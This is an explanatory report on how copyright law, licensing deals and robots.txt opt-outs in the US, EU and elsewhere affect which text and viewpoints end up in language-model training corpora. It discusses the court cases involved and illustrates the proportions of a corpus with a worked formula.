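# How data licensing regimes could change which human values end up represented in AI models

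## How permission to use text can affect a model's values

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from news stories, forum arguments, textbooks, court filings and other text that people mostly wrote for different purposes. Developers gather this text into a *training corpus*, and much of it belongs to somebody. Copyright law, paid licences and the notices that websites post for automated visitors limit which text developers can use. Together, these rules make up a data licensing regime.

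A licensing regime sorts text by ownership, price and age, not by the opinions in it. But people with different beliefs tend to write in different places, and the owners of some of those places are far more likely than others to refuse permission or ask for payment. A rule about ownership can therefore change whose moral and political views are in a model's training data, though it is harder to establish whether it also changes the model's answers.

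### How developers make a model, and where permission comes in

Developers usually build their collection of training text on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that a nonprofit maintains. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that the archive holds more than 300 billion pages and adds 3 to 5 billion every month. Developers also add text from their own crawlers (programs that visit websites and copy the pages), books, scientific papers, computer code and material they have paid for.

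Nearly every one of these sources has its own permission rule. European Union law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows several different rules applying to a single model. OpenAI designs its crawler to follow robots.txt, a file in which a website tells automated visitors which pages they may fetch, though compliance is voluntary. For pages in Common Crawl, which a third party copied, the company applies the same signals where it can find them. Partnership contracts can give it access to archives that are not public, but it does not pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available pages. ChatGPT users can opt out of having their conversations used for training. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, also lists physical texts that the company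 acquired, to which robots.txt does not apply.

Next, developers filter the text by removing duplicates, unsafe material and junk. They also give extra weight to sources they consider good, typically Wikipedia and books, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). These choices can matter more than the legal ones. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that releases its training data along with its models, assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text for Olmo 3 (a token is a word or a piece of one). It trained the model on a mix of about 6 trillion, so at least a third of the text it could have used was left out.

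Developers can also check permission again after text has been collected. The Swiss developers of Apertus, an open model, checked websites' robots.txt files from January 2025 and deleted any content the files blocked AI crawlers from collecting, going back to crawls from 2013. *Apertus* (2025) estimates that this removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the multilingual text. Developers who follow robots.txt files usually check them only when crawling, so if a site's owner opts out later, the site's text stays in the older copies.

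The next stage, *pretraining*, is by far the largest. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a *base model*, which can continue a sermon or a party manifesto in the same style but does not reliably answer questions. Nobody grants or refuses permission during this stage, and a website that opts out afterward can affect only later models.

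Many developers now add *midtraining*, which *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines as any phase between pretraining and the final stages, usually on more specialised text. Midtraining uses less text than pretraining, so how much a licensed archive influences the model depends heavily on which phase the developer uses it in. An archive of one billion tokens would be about 0.02% of Olmo 3's pretraining text but 1% of its 100 billion tokens of midtraining text.

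*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant, using example answers, judgements of which answers are better, and tasks that a program can mark. It uses comparatively little text. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives a figure of 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, under one per cent of the total. But developers target values directly at this stage. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes the goal as an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how the model should act. Copyright in web pages has little direct effect here because the examples come largely from paid professionals, users who give permission, and other AI models. Those models also learned from human text, so the permissions covering that text can still have an indirect effect.

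### Three things "represented" can mean

People who worry that a model fails to represent a community may have quite different failures in mind.

One is about *default opinions*, the views a model gives when nobody has asked it to take a particular perspective. Researchers usually test these by asking the model survey questions and comparing its answers with a population's. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes a demanding standard called "distributional" pluralism, under which a model's answers should vary in the same proportions as the population's. The paper also notes that a model meeting this standard would often express a common opinion even if it is harmful. A model that always gives the same answer fails the standard on most contested questions. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) took a standard set of international survey questions and found that in 56.8% of the question-and-country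 pairs, no answer had more than 60% support. When the researchers simply asked models for an answer, the models still put too much weight on one option.

A model's *range* is its ability to state a group's views accurately on request. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) calls this steerability. The researchers described a group in the prompt in three ways, kept whichever worked best for each question, and measured how closely the answers matched that group's survey responses. A model can score well for several groups that disagree with one another, but its default opinions cannot match all of them. The categories blur in practice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reclassified one study that its authors had called distributional, because the study measured how many views the model covered and not how often each came up.

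Then there is *knowledge* of a community: its vocabulary, history, practices and internal disagreements. Here an answer can simply be wrong.

A legal change can affect what a model knows about a group, and how well it imitates the group's members, without much changing the model's default opinions. Suppose the publisher of a small religious denomination withdraws its archive. The model may lose much of what it knew about the denomination's doctrine, and its imitation of a believer may become a caricature. Its default opinions on moral questions might hardly change, because the archive was a tiny part of the corpus and post-training had more influence on those opinions. A licensing deal for the same archive could add knowledge without making the model any more inclined to agree with the denomination.

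Measures of how a model handles political views can move in opposite directions, as they did in Anthropic's own tests, though copyright had nothing to do with the change. The company gives its models pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and another Claude model grades the answers. Without added instructions, the score for treating both sides equally well rose from 86.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 97.9% for Sonnet 5.5, while the share of answers that acknowledged other points of view fell from 45.7% to 41.4%. On Anthropic's website, where standing instructions tell the model to be even-handed, Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other views 60.2% of the time. So a model's *expressed values*, the opinions and moral judgements in its answers, can change even when its training data stays the same.

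### The arithmetic of selection

The effect of permission on the corpus itself is easier to pin down. Divide the text into groups, by language, type of website or anything else. Let *w* be a group's share of the text before a rule changes, and *a* the fraction of its text that stays available afterwards. Then:

new share of a group = (*w* × *a*) ÷ (the sum of *w* × *a* over all groups)

The bottom line is the fraction of the whole corpus that survives. Here is an example with invented numbers:

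| Kind of text | Share before | Fraction still available | *w* × *a* | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 20% | 0.4 | 0.08 | 9.8% |
| Forums | 30% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 29.3% |
| Everything else | 50% | 1.0 | 0.50 | 61.0% |

A group's share of the corpus falls if it loses a larger fraction of its text than the whole corpus does, and rises if it loses a smaller one. News loses 60% of its text and about half its share. Forums lose a fifth of their text but almost none of their share, because the whole corpus shrinks by nearly as much, to 0.82 of its old size. Text that nobody withdrew gains share even though no pages are added. If every group had lost the same fraction, *a* would appear in every term of the numerator and denominator and cancel out, so the corpus would be smaller but its proportions would be unchanged.

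With the Apertus figures, *a* is 0.92 for English and 0.96 for multilingual text. A corpus split evenly between the two would end up 48.9% English, which is a small shift. But these averages can hide large losses in particular kinds of text, such as news, because news publishers refuse AI crawlers much more often than most sites do.

The value of *a* also depends on how a rule treats website owners who state no preference. Apertus uses text unless the site has objected. For image data, *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares two ways of filtering a large collection of web documents. Excluding only the sites that had opted out removed roughly 2% of the collection. Keeping only sites that appeared in the developers' database of robots.txt files would have removed roughly 96%. Most website owners never express a preference, so a law that requires consent in advance could change a corpus far more than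 one that lets owners object.

Developers can counteract these shifts. In the example above, they could restore news to 20% by repeating each remaining article about 2.3 times, but the text from the newspapers that left would still be missing. If those newspapers differ in outlook from the ones that stayed, the formula won't account for the difference, because it is based on the assumption that a group's remaining text is representative of what was there before.

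Outsiders cannot fill in the numbers for commercial models. AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Ireland, found in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most also did not state which version of Common Crawl they used.

### Levendowski's argument and the first reply

The worry that copyright skews what AI systems learn predates ChatGPT. In *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, Amanda Levendowski (2018) argued that the law pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", meaning text that is easy to get and legally safe, even if it is a poor sample of humanity. By her account, infringement could cost up to $150,000 per copy, and few developers could afford the risk. Facebook could collect text from its own users and IBM could buy other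 companies' data, but newcomers had to use whatever was readily available.

Her main example is a set of 1.6 million emails among employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. A federal regulator put them online in 2003. Copyright still covers some of them, but nobody expects a former employee to sue, so researchers have used them heavily ever since, although they show only how one company's staff wrote to each other.

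Out-of-copyright books carry no legal risk. When Levendowski was writing, out-of-copyright American works were mostly those published before 1923, when published authors were whiter, wealthier and more often Western than they are now. Levendowski imagined a teenager asking an assistant trained only on such books whether she might be queer. The assistant would recognize "queer" only as an insult or a synonym for "odd", and could not explain what "LGBTQ" stood for. The problem remains. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large collection of text that developers can use freely, notes that many of its out-of-copyright sources date from the 18th and 19th centuries or earlier.

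She proposed relying on *fair use*, the American doctrine under which courts weigh four factors to decide whether someone may copy a work without permission. No court had yet ruled on AI training when she wrote. If training counted as fair use, she reasoned, developers could add other copyrighted works to dilute the biased sources and fill particular gaps. People still use this argument in policy debates. For example, Brian Williamson, a consultant whose clients have included technology companies, quotes her in support of treating training as fair use, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute.

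Fast Forward Labs, a machine-learning research group, responded within months of the draft in a newsletter article, *Bias Mitigation Using the Copyright Doctrine of Fair Use* (2017). It found her legal analysis persuasive but thought she had overstated the benefits, because recent textbooks need not be any less biased than Wikipedia, which developers were already using. Michael Carroll, a lawyer, agreed with her conclusion in *Using Fair Use to Reduce Algorithmic Bias* (2019), a review for the online journal Jotwell, but found her treatment of the four fair-use factors a little thin, particularly on the existing market for licences.

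The reply is convincing, and Levendowski's opening example supports it. The example is word2vec, a Google tool from 2013 that learned word associations from news articles and completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". Those articles were recent, professional and under copyright, and Google had negotiated licences with news agencies. Levendowski concedes that copyrighted works contain bias too. She adds in a footnote that access does not guarantee representation, since voice assistants of the time could not answer basic questions about women's health even though modern text on the subject existed.

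Still, the two sides are partly talking about different things. The case of the teenager is mainly about knowledge, and there Levendowski seems clearly right, since careful training will not teach a model a word that is missing from its corpus. The textbook objection is about default opinions. Wider access makes it possible for a developer to correct those opinions, but does not correct them on its own.

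### From a permission rule to an answer

A ruling, law or contract changes what rights holders can demand, and they refuse, sell or do nothing. Developers comply, find the same text elsewhere, or fill the gap with repeated and AI-generated text. The proportions of the corpus shift, and pretraining carries some of that shift into the base model. Post-training then moves the model towards values the developer has chosen, and the instructions for a particular product adjust its answers again. Researchers can count refusals and, where a corpus is open, measure its proportions. The evidence for the later steps is much weaker. A group's share of the text is at best a rough guide to its values, because a website's owner decides on permission while the opinions belong to its many writers, who may agree on very little. The evidence is probably weakest for post-training, where a small amount of deliberately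 chosen material could cancel a change in the corpus, leave it alone or make it larger, and where outsiders can see very little of what commercial developers do.

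## United States court rulings on training without a licence

Courts have begun to test Levendowski's argument that AI training should count as fair use. Rights holders had filed over 100 copyright suits against AI companies by June 2026, and most of the suits depend on fair use, according to *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026). Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Three cases have shaped the argument most so far, two about books and one about summaries of legal rulings. The judges disagreed on points that determine which text developers can use.

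### The four factors

Congress never defined fair use precisely. Section 107 of the Copyright Act asks judges to weigh four things together:

- why the defendant copied, including whether the use was commercial and whether it was *transformative*, meaning that it served a new purpose instead of replacing the original
- what sort of work it was, since novels get stronger protection than factual writing
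- how much the defendant took, compared with what the purpose required
- what the copying does to the market for the work, including markets the owner might reasonably enter later

AI developers usually copy whole works for commercial products, so the parties mostly dispute whether training is transformative and what counts as market harm. The defendant has to prove fair use, and the result depends on the product and the evidence, so a developer's win in a case about novels doesn't guarantee that another will win one about newspapers.

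### Two rulings about books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over how it built a digital library of books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Later it bought millions of print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

In June 2025, Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled separately on each way Anthropic had copied books. He held that training on the books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". Scanning purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones. Keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, even though Anthropic later used some of them for training. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude reproduced their text for users, which Alsup said would have made it a different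 case.

Under this reasoning, an author cannot keep a published book out of a training corpus. A developer needs a lawful copy, which may cost a few dollars second-hand, and the author has no more control over that purchase than over any other used-book sale.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims before they reached trial, or a little over $3,000 for each of about 480,000 books before lawyers' fees. It also had to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue over what its models produce. Alsup gave preliminary approval in September 2025. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, dates the final approval to July 2026, but that date needs checking against the court's docket because the article overstates another ruling.

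The settlement paid for far fewer books than Anthropic had downloaded, partly because many downloads were duplicates and partly because it covered only books whose owners had registered them with the US Copyright Office within certain deadlines. An author abroad who had never registered a book got nothing for it, even if Anthropic had downloaded it. So the authors with the most power to make a developer pay are those who already deal with the American copyright system.

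Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta. But the ruling applied only to those thirteen authors, and he stressed that they had made the wrong arguments.

He considered three ways in which training might harm the market for books. Llama might reproduce the text, but tests could not get it to produce more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Authors might lose licensing fees, but he refused to count that loss, for reasons explained below. He took the third harm, *market dilution*, most seriously. A model can generate huge numbers of competing books, which may depress sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. He thought authors would often win on this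 theory if they had evidence, but these authors had offered almost none.

Alsup had rejected much the same theory two days earlier. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison missed how quickly and cheaply a model can write.

The market dilution argument would protect some books more than others. Chhabria doubted that machine-written novels would take many readers from a famous author, but thought they could crowd out lesser-known authors. He said romance and spy novels might suffer, for example. If other courts accept this argument, developers may need permission most often for writing that is easy to imitate and for work by lesser-known writers.

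The judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup assessed the pirated library as a separate use. Chhabria treated Meta's downloads as a step towards training, so the training's transformative purpose counted in favour of the downloads. A claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them remained open. The disagreement matters a great deal for which books enter the training corpus, because pirate libraries hold many that would be slow or difficult to buy one at a time.

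### The Copyright Office and market dilution

The US Copyright Office took dilution seriously before Chhabria did. In a draft report on generative AI training published in May 2025, it counted dilution as a market harm, though it admitted that this was uncharted territory. It also counted lost licensing fees where licences were available or likely to become so. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, depending on the source of the works, the purpose of the model and the controls on its output. Noncommercial research was more likely to qualify than a company's training on pirated works to produce competing material when it could reasonably have bought licences. The Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention.

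The Copyright Office's draft report does not bind judges, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, urged courts to ignore its fair-use analysis. EFF's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, which Techdirt reposted from the group's blog, argues that the dilution theory confuses training a model with what people later do with it, and that no precedent supports the theory. It also argues that copyright does not exist to prevent competition from original works, even if an author loses sales.

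EFF also questioned the evidence for the theory's assumption that books in the same genre are good substitutes for one another. It doubted that fans of Julia Quinn's Bridgerton novels would settle for any romance. They probably wouldn't, but Quinn is the kind of established author whom Chhabria expected to be safe, so the example does little to answer the worry about unknown writers. Sales data could test that worry, but the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had not supplied any.

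### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first ruling from an appeals court concerned summaries of legal points. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service for lawyers. Its editors write these summaries of court opinions, called headnotes, and try to keep each one under 800 characters. Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS Intelligence to compete with Westlaw. Lawyers asked the ROSS search engine questions in plain English, and it returned passages from about ten million court opinions, which are not copyrighted.

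ROSS asked for a licence to Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because the two companies were competitors. ROSS then hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to prepare training examples. LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each containing a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". It based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. The trial judge found the memo questions for 2,243 headnotes so close to Westlaw's wording that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

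In 2023, that judge, Stephanos Bibas, had left most of the fair-use dispute for trial. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* recounts that he changed his mind in February 2025. He decided the factors on the nature of the work and the amount taken in favour of ROSS, and those on purpose and market harm in favour of Thomson Reuters. ROSS was trying to replace Westlaw, but Bibas went further than the facts required and added that an effect on "a potential market for AI training data is enough", as *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) highlights.

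The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, upheld his decision on 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. Writing for the three judges, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough to qualify for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for "a highly similar purpose" while aiming to compete directly.

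ROSS had argued that its use was different because customers never saw a headnote. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), a company blog post about the opinion, explains that this argument failed because Westlaw used headnotes to help people find law, and ROSS used them to build a tool that did the same. The court called ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS also relied on older cases that let programmers copy software when this was necessary to make different programs work together. But ROSS could have written its questions from the free court opinions, and had used headnotes because it was easier.

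The Third Circuit also disagreed with Bibas about the amount taken. Although ROSS had copied only a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes and showed none of them to the public, the court concluded that it had taken more than it needed, because the judicial opinions were free and its purpose was hardly new. If other courts apply this test to general-purpose models, developers will have to explain why free text would not have been enough. That could push them towards the low-friction sources that worried Levendowski, although a developer with a more transformative purpose would have a better answer than ROSS did.

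The Third Circuit's statement of its holding rests on originality, similar purpose and direct competition. It does not contain the rule Mills reports, that AI training is not fair use whenever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Brinsa also reports that Thomson Reuters won on market harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw. Thomson Reuters did claim harm to a potential market for training data, one of three harms it raised at the June 2026 hearing, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. But the Third Circuit did not adopt Bibas's sentence about that market as its holding just by upholding his result.

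The opinion also describes the ROSS system as "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages rather than writing new ones. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, pointed out two other differences: headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed with its source more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do.

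Lawyers still expect the decision to matter in other cases. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* predicts that lawyers will test its reasoning in pending cases almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the fair use analysis should concern companies being sued over generative AI.

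Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision on both fair use and *merger*, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. Merger also matters for reference works, because the more readily courts protect short factual summaries, the more of the useful, plainly written text in a corpus is under copyright.

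The ruling has little direct effect on training data. Court opinions remain free to train on, but a competitor cannot train on a publisher's notes about them without permission. The reasoning could matter more for news. A chatbot that summarises today's events has a purpose closer to a newspaper's than to a novelist's, so a court comparing purposes might allow training on old novels but not on news reports.

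### The cases against OpenAI

That question is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, in suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors. In September 2026 Microsoft asked him to rule that training on books and news was fair use (Law360, *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*). The US government supported the developers that month, telling the judge that training on copyrighted text should not expose them to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organisations replied in October that the companies wanted to be free to copy entire articles (Law360, *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

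Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. The law ordinarily sets minimum damages of $750 per infringed work, which would total $8.1 billion if every work qualified separately. Many might not, since courts can treat a collection as a single work, but the figure helps explain why developers sign contracts or settle before anyone knows what the law requires.

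His decision will not bind the California judges. The Third Circuit's decision does not bind him either, and any appeal would go to the Second Circuit in New York, which has its own precedents on licensing markets.

### Do licensing deals create the harm they are used to prove?

Publishers say that unlicensed training deprives them of licence fees, and they point to AI companies that have paid for similar text. Defendants reply that this argument is circular, because a publisher is entitled to a fee only if the use is not fair. A publisher could charge for any use, so if a lost fee counted as harm, the publisher would always win on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. The problem gets worse when a developer buys a licence to avoid a lawsuit, because the next publisher can cite that deal as proof of a market.

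In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost licence fees as harm when an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles, because publishers were already selling permission to photocopy through a central clearing house. The court limited this reasoning to markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". In a 2006 case about small reproductions of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history book, the same court refused to count lost fees because the use was transformative.

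Together, these cases make the licensing question depend largely on the first fair use factor. A judge who thinks training is highly transformative can disregard the lost fees, as Alsup and Chhabria both did. Bibas thought ROSS's use was not transformative and counted the fees. Some circularity remains, since whether a market is "likely to be developed" depends partly on whether courts will make developers pay.

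Law professors have filed briefs on both sides. Matthew Sag filed *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* in the OpenAI litigation in October 2026. Sag (2026) argues that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, that licences which grant access or avoid litigation do not establish a broader market, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible. Fifteen professors supported Thomson Reuters in *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues, 2025). They reject the objection that counting a potential licensing market is circular, and maintain that an owner's refusal to license does not change the analysis. The refusal mattered in the ROSS case because Thomson Reuters was claiming harm to a market in which it had declined to sell to ROSS.

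The professors are right that an owner may have a market before making its first sale, just as a film studio has the right to sequels before it makes one. But Sag is right to distinguish between kinds of deal. When a developer pays for a private archive or a well-organised data feed, it is buying something it could not otherwise get, so the price is weak evidence of what permission is worth. A payment for articles that anyone can read online is better evidence of a market for permission, although the developer may have paid out of fear of a lawsuit. The terms of the deals signed so far are often not public, and without them outsiders cannot tell these motives apart.

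### Which text each outcome leaves usable

The American cases could end in roughly three ways. Courts might find that training is broadly fair use, allow it only with lawfully acquired copies, or require a licence wherever a market for training rights exists. The table shows what would probably happen to different kinds of text under each outcome. It does not cover other countries' rules.

| Kind of text | Training broadly fair | Fair only with lawful copies | Licence needed where a market exists |
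|---|---|---|---|
| Public-domain and openly licensed text | Free | Free | Free |
| Personal blogs and small forums | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Probably free, since few owners sell training rights |
| Large forums and social networks | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Paid if the platform holds and sells the rights |
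| News on open web pages | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Free unless the site keeps crawlers out | Paid, or missing if the publisher refuses |
| News behind a paywall | Free once a developer has a copy | Needs lawful access | Paid, or missing if the publisher refuses |
| Books in print | Free, perhaps even from pirate libraries | The price of one copy | Paid, or missing if the owner refuses |
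| Old books with no traceable owner | Free if a copy is online | Usable if the developer can find a lawful copy | Unclear |
| Private archives | Paid | Paid | Paid |

A broad win for developers would keep the widest range of text available for training, though not all of it. Owners could no longer use copyright to object to training, so they would have more reason to rely on paywalls, contracts and technical blocks. Developers could still train on any text they managed to obtain, so blocked text would be missing only because crawlers could not reach it.

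Requiring lawful copies would remove pirate libraries and leave most other text in place. It would also be fairly cheap for books. If buying and scanning a used copy costs $20, the 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement would cost about $10 million, less than a hundredth of what the company paid. Supply would be a bigger problem than money. Bestsellers are easy to find second-hand, but a small press's poetry from the 1970s may not be for sale anywhere. Books that exist only in electronic form are often sold under licence terms, which may forbid copying.

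Courts would also have to decide what lawful access means on the web. Canadian news publishers raised a version of this question in October 2026 when they accused Anthropic of getting around technical protections, according to Mills. Sag would instead treat unsavoury sources as part of the market-harm analysis, not as a separate wrong. A developer might then be able to defend some pirated copies but still lose where it had avoided paying for access.

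A licence requirement would change the mix of training text most. News groups, academic publishers and trade publishers have text that developers want and staff who can negotiate, so developers would have to pay for their work. A wealthy developer might buy most of it, while a small one might use almost none. Owners could also refuse to license their work at any price, as Thomson Reuters did. A refusal can remove a whole outlet with a distinct outlook from the training data, whereas the effect of a high price depends on each developer's budget.

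Sag thinks nobody could license text at the scale of the internet. EFF makes a milder claim, that finding copyright holders and getting their permission would be daunting for the richest companies and impossible for smaller ones. They are surely right that it would be hard, but under this rule part of the difficulty would disappear. Where nobody can sell a licence, there is no market to harm, so developers could use the text for free. Professional writing would be expensive, while old personal blog posts would cost nothing. A corpus built on a low budget would therefore lean towards writing by amateurs, governments and authors who died long ago.

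The corpus would not favour free text forever, because collecting societies could start selling licences for large groups of small authors, whose text would then cost money. Meta found while exploring book licences that some publishers could not sell training rights because the authors had kept them. Building a market would therefore take time, and the authors whom agents and societies reached last would stay in the corpus unpaid for longest.

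No court has yet adopted that rule for a general-purpose model. Bartz is closest to the lawful-copy outcome, and Kadrey could lead to a licence requirement for particular genres if authors prove market dilution. Until appeals courts settle the matter, a developer's safest choices are uncopyrighted text, text it has bought and text whose owners are unlikely to sue.

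## Opt-out, exception and compulsory-payment laws in other countries

American judges decide fair use one case at a time, so a text's legal status can stay uncertain for years. Many other countries have either written a rule on copying text for automated analysis or refused to write one. These laws differ most importantly in how they treat a text whose owner does nothing, because most owners do nothing.

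The table compares six places on that point. It covers only commercial training where the developer copies the text in that country.

| Place | If the owner does nothing | What the owner can do | Whose choices shape the corpus most |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers may use the text | Post an opt-out that machines can read | Website owners and the platforms that host them |
| Japan | Developers may use the text | Restrict access, or sell a database for AI training | Developers |
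| Singapore | Developers may use text they can lawfully reach | Restrict access | Developers, and owners who charge for access |
| India (proposed in 2025) | Developers may use the text but must pay | Claim a share of the money | Developers |
| Australia | Developers need a licence | Sell, give away or refuse permission | Owners with staff to negotiate |
| United Kingdom | Developers need a licence | Sell, give away or refuse permission | Owners with staff to negotiate |

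### The European Union: owners must object

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, adopted three years before ChatGPT was released, has two exceptions for *text and data mining*, which it defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and museums mine works for scientific research, and owners cannot object. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, if they have lawful access to the text and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. Article 4(3) gives machine-readable means as the appropriate way to reserve that right for online text.

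The AI Act, a 2024 law on AI products, also requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations (Article 53(1)(c)). Before this, if a developer ignored an opt-out, the owner could only sue for copyright infringement. Now the European Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

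Very few website owners opt out. Lawenda (2026, *Who sets the consent signal?*) checked about 3.4 million websites in five EU countries and found opt-outs on between 0.70% of sites (Germany) and 3.82% (the Czech Republic). Hosting platforms had set many of these opt-outs by default. Website owners also often don't own the copyright in the content on their sites. A novelist whose story is on a magazine's website has to rely on the magazine to opt out, and if another site copies the story, the magazine's opt-out does not cover that copy.

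Lawyers have argued about what counts as machine-readable. Many sites forbid automated copying in their terms of use, which are written in ordinary prose. In a German case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that had included one of his pictures in an image dataset in 2021, although the picture agency's terms banned automated programs. Hamburg's higher regional court ruled against him in December 2025, partly because he had not shown that the software of 2021 could interpret such a ban. Under that test, a ban that had no effect in 2021 might be a valid opt-out today, because language models can now read terms of use easily.

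The practical effect would probably be small. Lawenda also looked for opt-outs on terms pages and estimated that at most 0.092% of reachable sites in any of the five countries had one. In Germany, counting them would add about 5% to the number of sites that opt out. But these are counts of sites, and one large publisher can hold more text than thousands of small sites.

### GEMA v. OpenAI and text that models memorise

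EU copyright law has no separate definitions for AI, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) points out, so courts must decide whether training a chatbot counts as text and data mining. A regional court in Munich issued an early ruling on this question on 11 November 2025. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known songs in response to simple requests.

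According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and copyright litigation in the EU and the UK*, the court held that the exception generally covers text and data mining for AI training. It also held that a model which has memorised lyrics contains a copy of them, and that the exception does not cover this copy. Some commentators took the ruling to mean that the exception does not permit AI training, but Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) says the court reaffirmed that it does, as long as the training does not lead to memorisation. Open Future's reading is better, but the condition is hard to meet because developers cannot easily tell in advance which passages a model will memorise.

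GEMA later sued Suno, whose AI generates music. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* reports that the Munich court held Suno responsible for recognisable copies in its output and rejected the defence that users had written complex prompts. The prompts were simple, so the model's design and memorised training data determined most of the result.

Models tend to memorise passages that occur many times in the corpus, so under the Munich rule a cautious developer would remove or thin out the copyrighted text that people quote most, such as song lyrics, famous speeches and modern translations of scripture. These texts are a tiny part of any corpus, but they include much of what a community knows by heart. A model could still learn about a song from reviews and discussions of it, so it would mostly just become worse at quoting the song.

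### Like Company v. Google

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), has not yet ruled on generative AI. Its first case on the subject comes from Hungary, where Like Company sued Google over its chatbot, Gemini. Like Company runs several websites, including one that publishes free articles about Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes the company's main example, an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. When asked for a summary, Gemini included a 25-metre pool and concerns from critics, neither of which was in the article.

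Like Company based its claim on the right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over the "online use" of their publications, rather than on copyright. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thought the judges should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles and because training is not an online use. He answered them anyway for completeness, and concluded that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training on protected works.

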